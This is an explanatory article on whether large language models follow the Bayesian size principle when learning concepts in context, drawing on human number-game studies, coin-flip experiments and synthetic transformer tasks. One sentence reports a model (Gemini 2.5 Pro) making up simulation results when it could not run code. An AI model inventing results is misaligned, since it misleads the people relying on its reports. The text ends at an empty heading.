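# Do large language models follow the size principle when they learn a concept from a few examples?

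## What is the size principle, and how does the number game test it?

The size principle is a rule for learning a concept from positive examples, which are cases that belong to the concept, without any counterexamples. A learner who believes the examples were drawn from the concept should prefer the smallest concept that fits them, and more strongly as examples accumulate. For example, someone who hears "Austin, Dallas, Houston" thinks of cities in Texas sooner than cities in the United States, though both descriptions fit. The principle is part of a family of Bayesian models of human learning that psychologists developed in the late 1990s. A standard test is the number game, in which a learner sees a few whole numbers from 1 to 100 and judges which others belong with them.

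Researchers have since given the same game to large language models, neural networks that developers train mainly to predict the next word (or fragment of a word) in a text. A model answers a question by continuing the text it receives, called the prompt. It can also learn a pattern from examples in the prompt without further training, an ability known as in-context learning. To test whether models follow the size principle when they learn this way, we need to know exactly what it requires, and to compare them with people, we also need to know how closely people follow it.

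### The case of 2, 16 and 4

Suppose a computer program produces whole numbers up to 100 according to some rule, and it has produced 2, 16 and 4. Will it also produce 12? *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) opens with this case and notes that people tend to favour powers of 2, which would exclude 12. But the three numbers also fit a program that produces even numbers, and that program could produce 12.

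A hypothesis is a candidate concept that may explain the examples, such as "powers of 2" or "even numbers". Its extension is the set of numbers it covers, and its size, written |h|, is how many numbers are in that set. Between 1 and 100, "powers of 2" has size 7 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and "even numbers" has size 50.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, p(h), which is the probability of each hypothesis before any example arrives. The likelihood, p(X | h), is the probability of seeing the examples X if h were the true concept. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, p(h | X), the probability of the hypothesis once the examples are in:

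p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) × p(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner computes the product for every hypothesis, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

The size principle comes in through the likelihood. If the program draws its outputs at random from the concept, with every member equally likely, then any particular power of 2 has a 1 in 7 chance of turning up under the hypothesis "powers of 2", and any particular even number a 1 in 50 chance under "even numbers". The chances of independent draws multiply, so for n examples

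p(X | h) = 1/|h|^n if all n examples lie in h, and 0 otherwise.

Strong sampling is the assumption that the examples are drawn at random from the concept itself. Under this assumption, if two hypotheses both fit n examples, the likelihood of the smaller is (larger size / smaller size)ⁿ times that of the larger, so the preference for the smaller grows exponentially with the number of examples. For the two hypotheses here, the factor is 50/7, or about 7, after one example and (50/7)³, or about 364, after three.

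The learner can judge whether 12 belongs to the concept without settling on a single hypothesis. In hypothesis averaging, the probability that a new item belongs is the total posterior probability of all the hypotheses that contain it. Suppose the only hypotheses are "even numbers" and "powers of 2", and they start out equally probable. Only "even numbers" contains 12, so the probability that 12 belongs is the posterior probability of "even numbers".

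| Examples so far | Likelihood under powers of 2 | Likelihood under even numbers | Ratio | Probability of 12, strong sampling | Probability of 12, weak sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/7 | 1/50 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 2, 16 | 1/49 | 1/2,500 | 51 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 2, 16, 4 | 1/343 | 1/125,000 | 364 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

There is a more intuitive route to the same conclusion. If the program were really drawing from all fifty even numbers, the chance that three draws in a row would land on powers of 2 is (6/50)³, or about 1 in 580. Psychologists call such a run a suspicious coincidence: the examples all fall in a small set when a larger one was supposedly their source. (Strictly, the formula allows the same number to come up twice. For a program that never repeats itself the ratio after three examples would be 560 instead of 364, so little hangs on this.)

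The last column of the table instead assumes weak sampling, in which someone picks the examples without regard to the concept and then labels them. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013), in *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*, illustrate the contrast with a parent teaching a child the word "ball". The parent samples strongly by showing the child many different balls and no other toys, and weakly by picking toys at random and saying whether each is a ball. In the second case, the choice of toy carries no information about how large the category is. Under weak sampling, the likelihood is therefore 1 if all the examples lie in h and 0 otherwise. An example can eliminate a hypothesis (the number 2 eliminates "odd numbers"), but the remaining hypotheses keep their original relative odds. So the probability of 12 stays at 0.5 as long as both hypotheses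 fit.

### Why the learner still needs a prior

A learner who looked only at likelihood would conclude that the program produces exactly the numbers it has already produced, and would never generalise. Under strong sampling, the hypothesis "powers of 2 except 32", which has six members including 2, 4 and 16, has a likelihood (7/6)³, or about 1.6, times that of "powers of 2". The likelihood of the set {2, 4, 16} is nearly 13 times that of "powers of 2". Giving the hypotheses equal priors does not solve the problem. Sixteen sets of powers of 2 contain 2, 4 and 16, and if the learner starts out thinking them equally probable, strong sampling puts the probability that 8 belongs at only about one third.

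The remedy is to give such contrived sets a low prior, or none. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum leaves out candidates like "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" as psychologically implausible. His model has 5,083 hypotheses. Thirty-three are rules based on a mathematical property: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. The other 5,050 are intervals, one for every unbroken run of numbers between 1 and 100. Tenenbaum divides half of the prior probability equally among the rules and the other half among the intervals, favoring intervals about ten numbers wide.

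"Smallest" means smallest among the hypotheses the learner considers. Two learners can both follow the size principle exactly and give different answers about 12 because they started with different hypotheses.

Averaging over thousands of hypotheses produces graded answers instead of a yes or no. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive version of the model, shows the calculation. Its version of "powers of 2" starts at 2 and has six members, and it gives the rules two thirds of the prior. After the single example 16, the posterior is 0.33 for "powers of 4", 0.16 for "powers of 2", 0.10 each for "squares" and "numbers ending in 6", and 0.08 for "multiples of 8", with smaller amounts on other rules and many intervals. The number 64 belongs to all of those five sets except "numbers ending in 6", and its probability of being in the concept is 0.74. The number 8 belongs to only two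 of the five and gets 0.36. No rule contains both 16 and 17, but many short intervals do, and 17 gets 0.15. After 8, 2 and 64 are added as examples, "powers of 2" has nearly all of the posterior, and 4 and 32 are the only unseen numbers that remain likely.

A strong prior can also produce the same guesses as the size principle. Suppose a learner assumes weak sampling but considered "powers of 2" 364 times as probable as "even numbers" before seeing any examples. After 2, 16 and 4, this learner gives 12 a probability of 0.003, the same as in the table, but would have given that probability after the first example too. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), Navarro, Dry and Lee describe two participants whose answers were similar after three examples but diverged as more came in. Under their model, the answers were similar at first because the participants' priors and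 sampling assumptions happened to offset each other. Evidence for the size principle therefore has to come from guesses that narrow as examples accumulate, even though the new examples rule nothing out.

### What people do in the number game

The number game goes back to Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis. In an experiment from the thesis, eight people imagined a computer program that answers "yes" or "no" to any number according to some simple concept. They saw one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program answers "yes" to, and rated how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the same concept.

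After seeing only 16, people rated most test numbers about the same, slightly preferring 8 to 9 or 6, and 17 to 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every test number close to 1 if it was a power of 2 and close to 0 if it was not. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same for multiples of 10. Their ratings followed these rules even though "even numbers" also fitted both sets and "multiples of 5" also fitted the second. When the four examples were merely close together, such as 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings were high near the examples and dropped below 0.5 for numbers more than 2 or 3 above the largest example or below the smallest.

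Tenenbaum argues that a single calculation produces both patterns of answers, without separate mental procedures for finding rules and measuring similarity. The arithmetic supports this. For 16, 8, 2 and 64, the likelihood of "powers of 2" is about 2,600 times that of "even numbers", so one hypothesis dominates the average and the answers become all-or-none. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best candidates are intervals of nearly the same size. The interval from 16 to 23 has eight members and the one from 15 to 24 has ten, so after four examples the likelihood of the smaller is only 2.4 times that of the larger. Many overlapping intervals keep a share of the posterior, and the answers therefore form a smooth gradient.

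Tenenbaum tested which parts of the model mattered by removing them one at a time. The full model accounted for 91% of the variance in people's average ratings. Replacing the strong-sampling likelihood with the 1-or-0 likelihood of weak sampling reduced this to 74%. The reduced model predicted ratings well after one example, but missed how much more narrowly people generalized after four. Keeping the size principle but removing the averaging, so that the model always used the smallest hypothesis that fitted, gave 47%, and this version generalized far too narrowly after one example. A word-learning task gave the same ordering. People saw either one object or three with a made-up name such as "blicket", and picked out other blickets from 24 test objects. After seeing three dalmatians they picked dalmatians, whereas after seeing one they were also open to other dogs and animals. The full model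 accounted for 98% of the variance in this task, compared with 83% without the size principle and 76% without averaging.

These are good fits, but the data set is small and rather favourable to the size principle. Eight people took part in the number experiment, and the figures describe their average responses. The instructions also told them that the examples were random members of the concept, which is the strong-sampling assumption. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason in line with the size principle when its premise plainly holds, but not that they do so by default.

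Bigelow and Piantadosi collected a much larger set of answers for *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (2016), with 272,700 yes-or-no judgments from 606 participants. They used 255 example sets of one to four numbers and asked about every number from 1 to 100 for each set. This gives between ten and eleven answers for each combination of set and number, though Padmanabhan and colleagues give an average of 12. The example sets came from 79 underlying concepts, some familiar, such as primes or squares, and others less so, such as numbers of the form 2^n + 1. As in Tenenbaum's study, people's answers sometimes followed a rule and sometimes depended on how close a number was to the examples.

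Researchers usually use this dataset to compare language models with people. A set of four numbers in it is generally not an earlier set of three with one more added, so comparing set sizes also means comparing different numbers. Participants were asked roughly the question at the head of this section, which was whether a program that produced these values would also produce another one. That wording suggests that the examples came from the concept, but it leaves open whether the program drew them at random.

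Perhaps for such reasons, these answers support the size principle less strongly than those in Tenenbaum's experiment. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) even found that their standard Bayesian model matched people's answers slightly better without the size principle.

### How far people assume strong sampling

Outside the number game, evidence on people's sampling assumptions is mixed. Xu and Tenenbaum reported in 2007 that adults and children learning new words changed how broadly they generalised depending on how the examples had been chosen. Their participants watched the examples being chosen.

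Navarro and colleagues gave people much less information. Twenty-two students saw, for instance, three temperatures at which a bacterium can survive, and used a slider to rate the chance that it would survive at each of 24 others. The sample then grew to five temperatures, and then to ten. Strong sampling implies that when new examples leave the edge of the range unchanged, people should think survival beyond that edge is less likely. Their ratings beyond the edge fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

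Behind that small average lay large differences between individuals. To measure them, Navarro and colleagues proposed a likelihood that mixes the two assumptions. A learner treats each example as strongly sampled with probability θ (theta) and as weakly sampled otherwise. For numbers up to 100 the likelihood of one example that fits h becomes

(1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h|

A θ of 1 is strong sampling and a θ of 0 is weak sampling. Some participants behaved as though θ were close to 1, others never narrowed their guesses, and most fell in between, usually nearer the weak end. In their discussion, Navarro and colleagues take 0.2 as a conservative value. For the examples 2, 16 and 4, with the same two hypotheses and equal priors, a learner with a θ of 0.2 gives 12 a probability of 0.25 after one example and 0.03 after three. By then the learner strongly favours powers of 2, but still gives 12 more than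 ten times the probability that a learner with a θ of 1 would.

In a second experiment, Navarro and colleagues tested whether the story around the task shifts θ. They asked 20 people to imagine themselves as explorers in the tropics. Some read that a local guide had handed them delicious fruit, which implies strong sampling. Others read that they had gathered the fruit themselves, more or less at random. The story made no detectable difference (p = .95), but with groups of eight and twelve, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The pattern of the data seemed to matter more. In the first experiment, people's answers were closer to strong sampling when the number of examples grew from one to three to five than when it grew from three to five to ten.

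Vong and colleagues suspected that the story had been too subtle, so they repeated the bacteria task with a more explicit version and 318 people recruited online. Some participants read that scientists had identified temperatures at which the bacteria were alive, and others that an automated process had tested various temperatures. This time, people who read about the scientists generalised less broadly than those who read about the automated process. With a single category to learn, however, they did not reliably narrow their guesses further as the number of examples rose from three to five to six. In a follow-up with 47 people and many more examples in the later rounds, participants did narrow their guesses considerably.

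## Why might a next-word predictor follow the size principle at all?

There is a simple argument that a good enough next-word predictor should prefer small concepts, even though its training objective doesn't include concepts or their sizes. The argument starts with how predictions are scored in training. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Over many texts, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

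Suppose some of the text consists of lists, each made by a writer who picked a concept and then wrote down random members of it. Suppose also that a million of these are lists of powers of 2 and another million are lists of even numbers, all up to 100. About 2,900 of the power-of-2 lists begin "2, 16, 4", because each of those numbers had a 1 in 7 chance of coming up. Only about 8 of the even-number lists do. Anyone predicting the fourth number should therefore assign a high probability to its being a power of 2. A program that counted how such lists continue would make the same prediction without representing any concept.

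In symbols, the best prediction for the next item y after the items X is a sum over concepts:

p(y | X) = Σ_h p(y | h) × p(h | X)

The predicted probability of y is an average of its probability under each concept h, weighted by the posterior probability of h. The prior is now how common each kind of list is in the text. Because the writers drew members at random, the likelihood is still 1/|h|^n, so the size principle follows without being explicitly taught.

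Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a general theory of in-context learning on this idea. One of their examples is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 continues with "Polish". In their account, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and a model must infer it to predict the rest of the document. The model then does the same with a prompt. Their concepts form a continuous family, so the sum becomes an integral:

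p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Wrong concepts contribute less and less to the integral because their weight relative to the true one is proportional to exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. For "even numbers" against "powers of 2", r is ln(7/50), or about −1.97. Three examples give exp(3 × −1.97), the same 1/364 as before.

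The theory assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly. It must also account for prompts that look unlike training text, since a biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, not from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model still reaches the best answer as examples accumulate, provided that the examples do more to distinguish the concepts than these odd transitions do to obscure them. In their experiments on small synthetic datasets, both transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older type) learned in context and were more accurate with more examples. But the theorem concerns which answer is most probable after very many examples, and doesn't establish how fast the probabilities shift over the first three or four, which is what the size principle describes.

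### Continuing a list and judging membership

The argument so far is about predicting the next item in a list. In the plain version of the number game that Padmanabhan and colleagues gave to language models, the models instead predict the word "yes" or "no".

Even an ideal learner gives different numbers when it judges whether y belongs to a concept and when it predicts whether y comes next. To predict the next item, it must multiply the posterior of each hypothesis that contains y by 1/|h| before adding them up, a step it skips when judging membership. Suppose again that "powers of 2" and "even numbers" are the only hypotheses and start out equally likely. After the single example 2, the number 8 certainly belongs and 12 belongs with probability 0.12, a ratio of about 8. As the next item in the list, 8 has a probability of 0.13 and 12 has 0.0025, a ratio of about 52. A predictor that never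 updated and kept both hypotheses at 0.5 would still rate 8 about eight times as likely as 12 to come next. So continuing a list with another power of 2 is not enough to show that a model follows the size principle, because the ratio also has to grow as examples accumulate.

A real model's best prediction for "yes" equals the ideal learner's answer only if the people who answered such questions in the training text knew the concept. Writers may say yes more often than no, or say yes to anything that the examples don't rule out. Some text also matches weak sampling. A table that labels every number from 1 to 100 as prime or not prime, for example, gives no reason to favour small concepts when predicting the labels. Developers also train chat models further on instructions and human ratings, after which the models' probabilities need not match the frequencies of any text. A model could therefore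 follow the size principle when it continues a list but not when it answers a question, or the reverse.

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on both kinds of task, using sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. In the judgment task, the model classified the sequence as coming from a random process or a non-random algorithm. In the generation task, it continued the sequence. This resembles the number game in that every flip that fits doubles the odds in favour of the pattern, because a fair coin can produce any of 2^n sequences of n flips, while a fixed pattern produces only one.

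In the judgment task, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) was at first highly confident that the sequence was random, then switched within a short stretch to high confidence that it was not. In the generation task, a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, switched similarly sharply from random-looking flips to repeating the pattern. For longer patterns, text-davinci-003 changed its continuations more gradually and never became nearly certain of the pattern, which suggests that a single model can behave differently on the two tasks.

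Averaging over hypotheses can also produce sharp switches, so the switches don't seem to be enough to support Bigelow and colleagues' interpretation that the models select one hypothesis at a time. If each flip doubles the odds of the pattern, exact averaging over two hypotheses gives an S-shaped curve, and the probability of the pattern climbs from 10% to 90% in six or seven flips. GPT-3.5 also did not produce realistic random sequences when asked to imitate a coin. It avoided long runs, as people do, and with a stated 50% chance of tails it mostly alternated heads and tails.

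### How well do models approximate the best predictor?

Lists in real text are rarely random draws. People write powers of 2 in order, so a list that begins "2, 16, 4" hardly ever occurs. A model's prediction after such a list depends on how the network generalises from other text, so the quality of the approximation matters a lot.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured that quality in a very simple setting, predicting a coin flip. It recorded the probabilities that several small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2, Phi-2, Mistral 7B and OLMoE, gave to "heads" and "tails". All the models started out favouring heads. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads barely helped the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. The instruction-trained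 versions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0 or 100.

Including actual coin flips in the prompt worked better than describing the coin. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B's predictions noticeably closer to the right probabilities, but even a hundred did not make them match. Model size made no clear difference. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the largest model mostly did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

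Gupta and colleagues then gave the models 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 of a coin with a 25% chance. A standard Bayesian learner keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, each starting from its prior, and weighs all flips equally. The models behaved more like a learner that multiplies both counts by a factor γ (gamma) before adding each new flip, so older flips count for less. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.47 for its instruction-trained version and 0.33 for OLMoE. With a γ of 0.33, all the flips before the latest one together count for at most about half a flip, so the paper's description of the discount as slight hardly fits the lower values.

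Forgetting of this kind would weaken the size principle. If a learner in the number game discounted old examples in the same way, the likelihood ratio between "powers of 2" and "even numbers" after 2, 16 and 4 would be about 185 with Llama's γ and about 17 with OLMoE's, instead of 364. With OLMoE's γ, the ratio could never rise above about 19, however many examples the learner saw. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the coin changed halfway through, and a learner who expects change should discount old flips. The models might forget less when the source stays the same.

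There is other evidence that the order of examples matters when it shouldn't. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors, reports that work from the same year found that the models violate the martingale property. A learner satisfies this property if its predictions stay the same, on average, as it adds examples generated from those predictions, when the order of examples carries no information. Bayesian learners satisfy it, so the finding is evidence that in-context learning is not exact Bayesian inference, though an approximate version could still favour small concepts.

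### Choosing between a broad and a narrow class

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) directly tested the choice between a larger and a smaller set of possibilities, whereas coin flips test only updating. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences generated from hidden concepts, so the argument's premise was true by design and they could calculate the best possible prediction at every step.

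Each sequence describes one function on the numbers 0 to 15 by listing inputs with their outputs. The function is drawn from either a broad class or a narrow one, with equal probability. The broad class contains all 16! (about 2 × 10^13) functions that give each input a different output. The narrow class contains only the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number to the input and wrap round after 15. Every rotation also belongs to the broad class, so pairs that fit a rotation always fit both classes.

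The logic of the size principle also applies to classes of functions. Suppose the pairs are 3→5, 7→9 and 10→12. The first pair has a probability of 1/16 under either class. Given that pair, the second and third are certain under the rotation class, but under the broad class they have probabilities of 1/15 and 1/14, because each output can be used only once. The three pairs therefore favour rotations by 15 × 14 = 210 to 1, which gives the rotation class a posterior probability of 0.995.

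A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to do this from next-item prediction alone. Dalal and colleagues inferred from its predictions the probability it implicitly gave the narrow class, which differed from the correct posterior by 0.04 on average. They also compared the spread of its predictions with the ideal spread, measured in bits, where 0 means certainty and 4 means all 16 outputs are equally likely. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the ideal is 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 for a learner that considers only the broad class.

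But the network had to be able to recognise the narrow class. In one variant, Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, changed their meanings in every sequence and put a key at the start. The network then predicted almost as if the narrow class did not exist, and scaling it up to 316 million parameters barely helped. Arbitrary symbols with fixed meanings caused no trouble. The average errors for different narrow classes were as follows:

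| Narrow class | What its functions do | Error with ordinary numbers (bits) | Error with changing symbols (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotations | Add a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Scalar multiplication | Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Affine maps | Multiply, then add | 1.11 | Also fails |
| Involutions | Swap numbers in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |

Involutions are easy because the network only has to detect that an earlier output has come back as an input, then look up its partner. The network failed to learn affine maps even with ordinary numbers, and one nine times larger did no better. Affine maps might still be learnable with a different training schedule. The network needed 80,000 training steps to learn rotations at all unless training started with mostly rotations, and Dalal and colleagues did not try a similar schedule for affine maps.

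These networks' failures are at least as informative about the number game as their successes. Training rewarded the networks for preferring the narrow class, but they still fell back on the broad one when they could not detect the pattern. Similarly, a language model that does not recognize 2, 16 and 4 as powers of 2 would treat them as even numbers, however well it weighs the other hypotheses.

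Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to five commercial models, all since superseded by newer ones. They told each model that f was a function on 0 to 15 with a different output for every input, listed some input-output pairs, and asked for the next output. All five became more certain as they were given more pairs, but none came close to the ideal. The average error in the implicit probability for the narrow class was 0.18 for GPT-4o, 0.29 for GPT-4.1, 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

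These errors are hard to interpret. The ideal learner assumes that half the functions are involutions, but the prompt never mentioned them. A model that assigned them a low prior probability would score badly even if it updated perfectly. The measurements were also coarse, using only the five most likely tokens for the OpenAI models and 20 sampled answers per query for the others.

### Next-token probabilities and written reasoning

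Dalal and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse with chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When GPT-4o answered directly, its next-token probabilities picked the correct output 21.4% of the time. When the prompt told models to think step by step, GPT-4o was right 9.0% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 7.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 6.0%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's next-token probabilities carry a Bayesian signal that its written reasoning does not bring out.

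The paper also reports that GPT-4o put 98.7% of its probability on the correct answer at "strong reciprocal positions", a subset of the queries. It gives no figure for the written answers on that subset, so the fair comparison is 21.4% against 9.0%. The 21.4% is better than it looks, because half the functions came from the broad class, where nobody could do much better than guess. Chance is also a little higher than the 6.25% that the paper uses. A model that guesses among the outputs not yet taken would be right about 8% of the time if the queries were spread evenly over zero to seven earlier pairs. GPT-4o's 9.0% fits the paper's description of its reasoning, in which it correctly noted that no output could repeat, missed the swapping pattern, and guessed among the remaining outputs.

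The gap looks real for GPT-4o, but the evidence comes from one prompt template and small samples. The gap also might not come from weighing classes of functions. After "f(3) = 9", a network that tends to repeat associations from earlier in the text may well complete "f(9) =" with 3, whether or not it accounts for how many functions swap their numbers.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. In one of their tasks, models had to classify an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt listed eight candidate classes, their prior probabilities and the distributions needed to calculate every likelihood. Without reasoning, all five models (Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen-3.6-35B) drifted far from the correct posterior within a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class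 at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal learner that chose its own experiments. With built-in reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of the task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could not run code, but matched the ideal learner when it could.

Reasoning also helped in the game of 20 Questions, where the models generated the candidate animals themselves. There, Gemma-4-31B's probabilities stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments of each answer for up to ten questions.

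Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. Filbry and colleagues used models with a built-in reasoning mode, while Dalal and colleagues asked their models to think step by step, and two of those were older models without such a mode. The tasks also differed. The protein prompt supplied every hypothesis, so the model only had to do the arithmetic, and animals are easy to think of. In the involution task, the model had to think of the narrow class itself before it could give that class any weight. The number game is closer to the involution task, because its prompt gives the examples but not the candidate concepts.

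## How can the size principle be detected in a model's answers?

A model given 2, 16 and 4 as examples of a concept may reject 12 because it follows the size principle, because it was already biased towards powers of 2, or because it rejects almost every number. Three signs help to distinguish the size principle from the other two explanations: the model prefers the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples, the preference grows as examples accumulate, and it disappears when the model is told that the examples were picked without regard to the concept.

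### What each sign rules out

A preference for the smallest set is weak evidence on its own, because a prior can also produce it. In the interval model that Navarro and colleagues use, an interval of size |h| has a prior proportional to |h|^(φ−1), where φ (phi) expresses how large the learner expects intervals to be. Strong sampling multiplies this by |h|^(−n) after n examples, so the posterior is proportional to |h|^(φ−1−n). A strong sampler with a φ of 2 and a weak sampler with a φ of 1 give identical answers after one example, because the exponent is 0 for both. After three examples, the strong sampler's exponent is −2, while the weak sampler's is still 0.

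How the preference grows with more examples is more informative. If "powers of 2" and "even numbers" are the only hypotheses, each new power of 2 lowers a strong sampler's log odds that 12 belongs by ln(50/7), or about 1.97, whatever the prior. On a graph of log odds against the number of examples, the prior therefore affects only where the line starts, and its slope depends on the sampling assumption.

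Narrowing can also have other causes. A new example may rule out a hypothesis that fit the earlier ones, as when 16 follows 2 and rules out "prime numbers". A model may also recognise a pattern only after several examples. A researcher has to keep the examples fixed and change the description of how they were selected to isolate the effect of the sampling assumption.

*Sampling assumptions*, an online introduction to the topic, gives a case based on a study by Xu and Tenenbaum. In one version, a teacher picks three blue circles from a pile and calls each one a "wug". In the other, the teacher picks only one, a child picks two more blue circles, and the teacher confirms that they are wugs too. The learner sees three blue wugs in both versions, but only the teacher's choices are evidence that wugs have to be blue. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property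 Induction*, tested this kind of difference with people. Participants followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but they did not follow it consistently.

The same comparison would be easy to run in the number game. One prompt could say that the program drew 2, 16 and 4 at random from the numbers that fit its rule, and another that a user drew them at random from 1 to 100 and the program accepted all three. With the same two hypotheses and equal priors, the probability that 12 fits the rule should be 0.003 if the program drew the numbers and 0.5 if the user did. A model that narrowed its guesses equally under both prompts would be favouring small sets even when the sampling doesn't justify it.

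Neither Padmanabhan and colleagues nor Bazigaran and Sohn varied the story about how the examples were chosen. Their studies can show whether models prefer small sets and whether they generalize more narrowly with more examples, but not whether a sampling assumption explains this behavior.

### Scoring yes-or-no answers with F1

Padmanabhan and colleagues asked each model about every number from 1 to 100 and compared the numbers it accepted with each hypothesis that fitted the examples. Their score, F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of accepted numbers that belong to the hypothesis, and recall is the share of the hypothesis that the model accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

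F1 = 2 × (accepted numbers that belong to h) / (all accepted numbers + |h|)

F1 ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It was chosen over plain accuracy because many hypotheses are small. A model that answered no to everything would be 93% accurate for "powers of 2", but its F1 would be 0.

For each number of examples, they report how often the smallest fitting hypothesis had the highest F1, and its average F1. If both rise as examples are added, they take this as a sign that the model is sensitive to suspicious coincidences. But both measures can be misleading. The scores below come from the formula alone, not from a language model.

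| What the model accepts | F1 against powers of 2 | F1 against even numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every number | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Only 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Only 2 and 16 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Only 2, 16 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Only 2, 16, 4 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

A model that always answers yes appears to prefer even numbers to powers of 2, even though it also accepts every odd number. Similarly, a model that answered yes to a random 57% of the numbers would score about 0.53 against even numbers and 0.12 against powers of 2. Answers unrelated to the numbers tend to score higher against the larger hypothesis.

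The model in the other four rows accepts only the n numbers it was shown. Its F1 against powers of 2 is 2n/(n + 7), which rises with every example and is always higher than its F1 against even numbers. By both results it follows the size principle, even though it has not generalised to any new numbers. Leaving the examples out of the scoring would reveal this, because its F1 on the remaining numbers would be 0.

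Choosing the hypothesis with the highest F1 can also miss real narrowing. Suppose a model accepts all 50 even numbers after one example, but after three accepts only the seven powers of 2 (including 1) and 13 other numbers, all even. Its answers still match "even numbers" slightly better than "powers of 2", by 0.54 to 0.52, so the preferred hypothesis has not changed. But the F1 for "powers of 2" has risen from 0.21 to 0.52, which is a good reason to report the F1 scores as well as the preferred hypothesis.

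Even the rise in average F1 needs a check, because new examples can change which hypothesis is the smallest. After 16 alone, the smallest rule that fits is "powers of 4", with four members. Adding 8 makes it "powers of 2", with seven, and then adding 24 makes it "multiples of 8", with twelve. A model that always answers yes would score 0.08, 0.13 and 0.21 against these three hypotheses. Padmanabhan and colleagues included an always-yes baseline, which guards against this problem, and its scores showed little trend in their data. They also built a version of the game with cities, in which they added examples one at a time to the same set. This avoids comparing unrelated sets, but the smallest hypothesis can still grow as examples are added.

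### Models that lean towards yes or no

Some models come close to the extreme cases in the table. With the plain prompt, Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the queries in the number game and GPT-3.5 to 4%. People answered yes to 24%, and the Bayesian model that Padmanabhan and colleagues used for comparison answered yes to 12%. A model that accepted only its examples would answer yes to between 1% and 4% of the queries, so GPT-3.5 could have generalised only slightly beyond its examples, whatever concept it inferred.

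Some of the replies counted as "no" may have been refusals to guess. Padmanabhan and colleagues searched each reply for "yes", "likely" and a few similar phrases, and counted replies without them as "no", including ones such as "impossible to predict". A model that often declined to guess would therefore appear to have a very narrow concept.

Psychologists distinguish between sensitivity and criterion in yes-or-no answers. Sensitivity is how well the answers separate the cases that deserve a yes from those that don't, and the criterion is how much evidence a yes requires. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The researchers shifted only a model's criterion, then trained student models to imitate it, and the students reproduced 88% to 104% of the shift. A model can evidently become more or less ready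 to say yes without any change in what it can tell apart. In the number game, a different prompt might also shift only the criterion, and the model would then accept more or fewer numbers for reasons unrelated to the size of concepts.

One way to separate the size principle from a model's general lean towards yes or no is to compare two queries under the same prompt. After the examples 2, 16 and 4, both 8 and 12 fit "even numbers", but only 8 fits "powers of 2". If a lean towards yes adds the same amount to the log odds of yes for both numbers, it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The size principle predicts that this difference in log odds grows with the number of examples. A general drift towards no, which a longer list in the prompt might cause by itself, would leave the difference unchanged.

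### One answer or many

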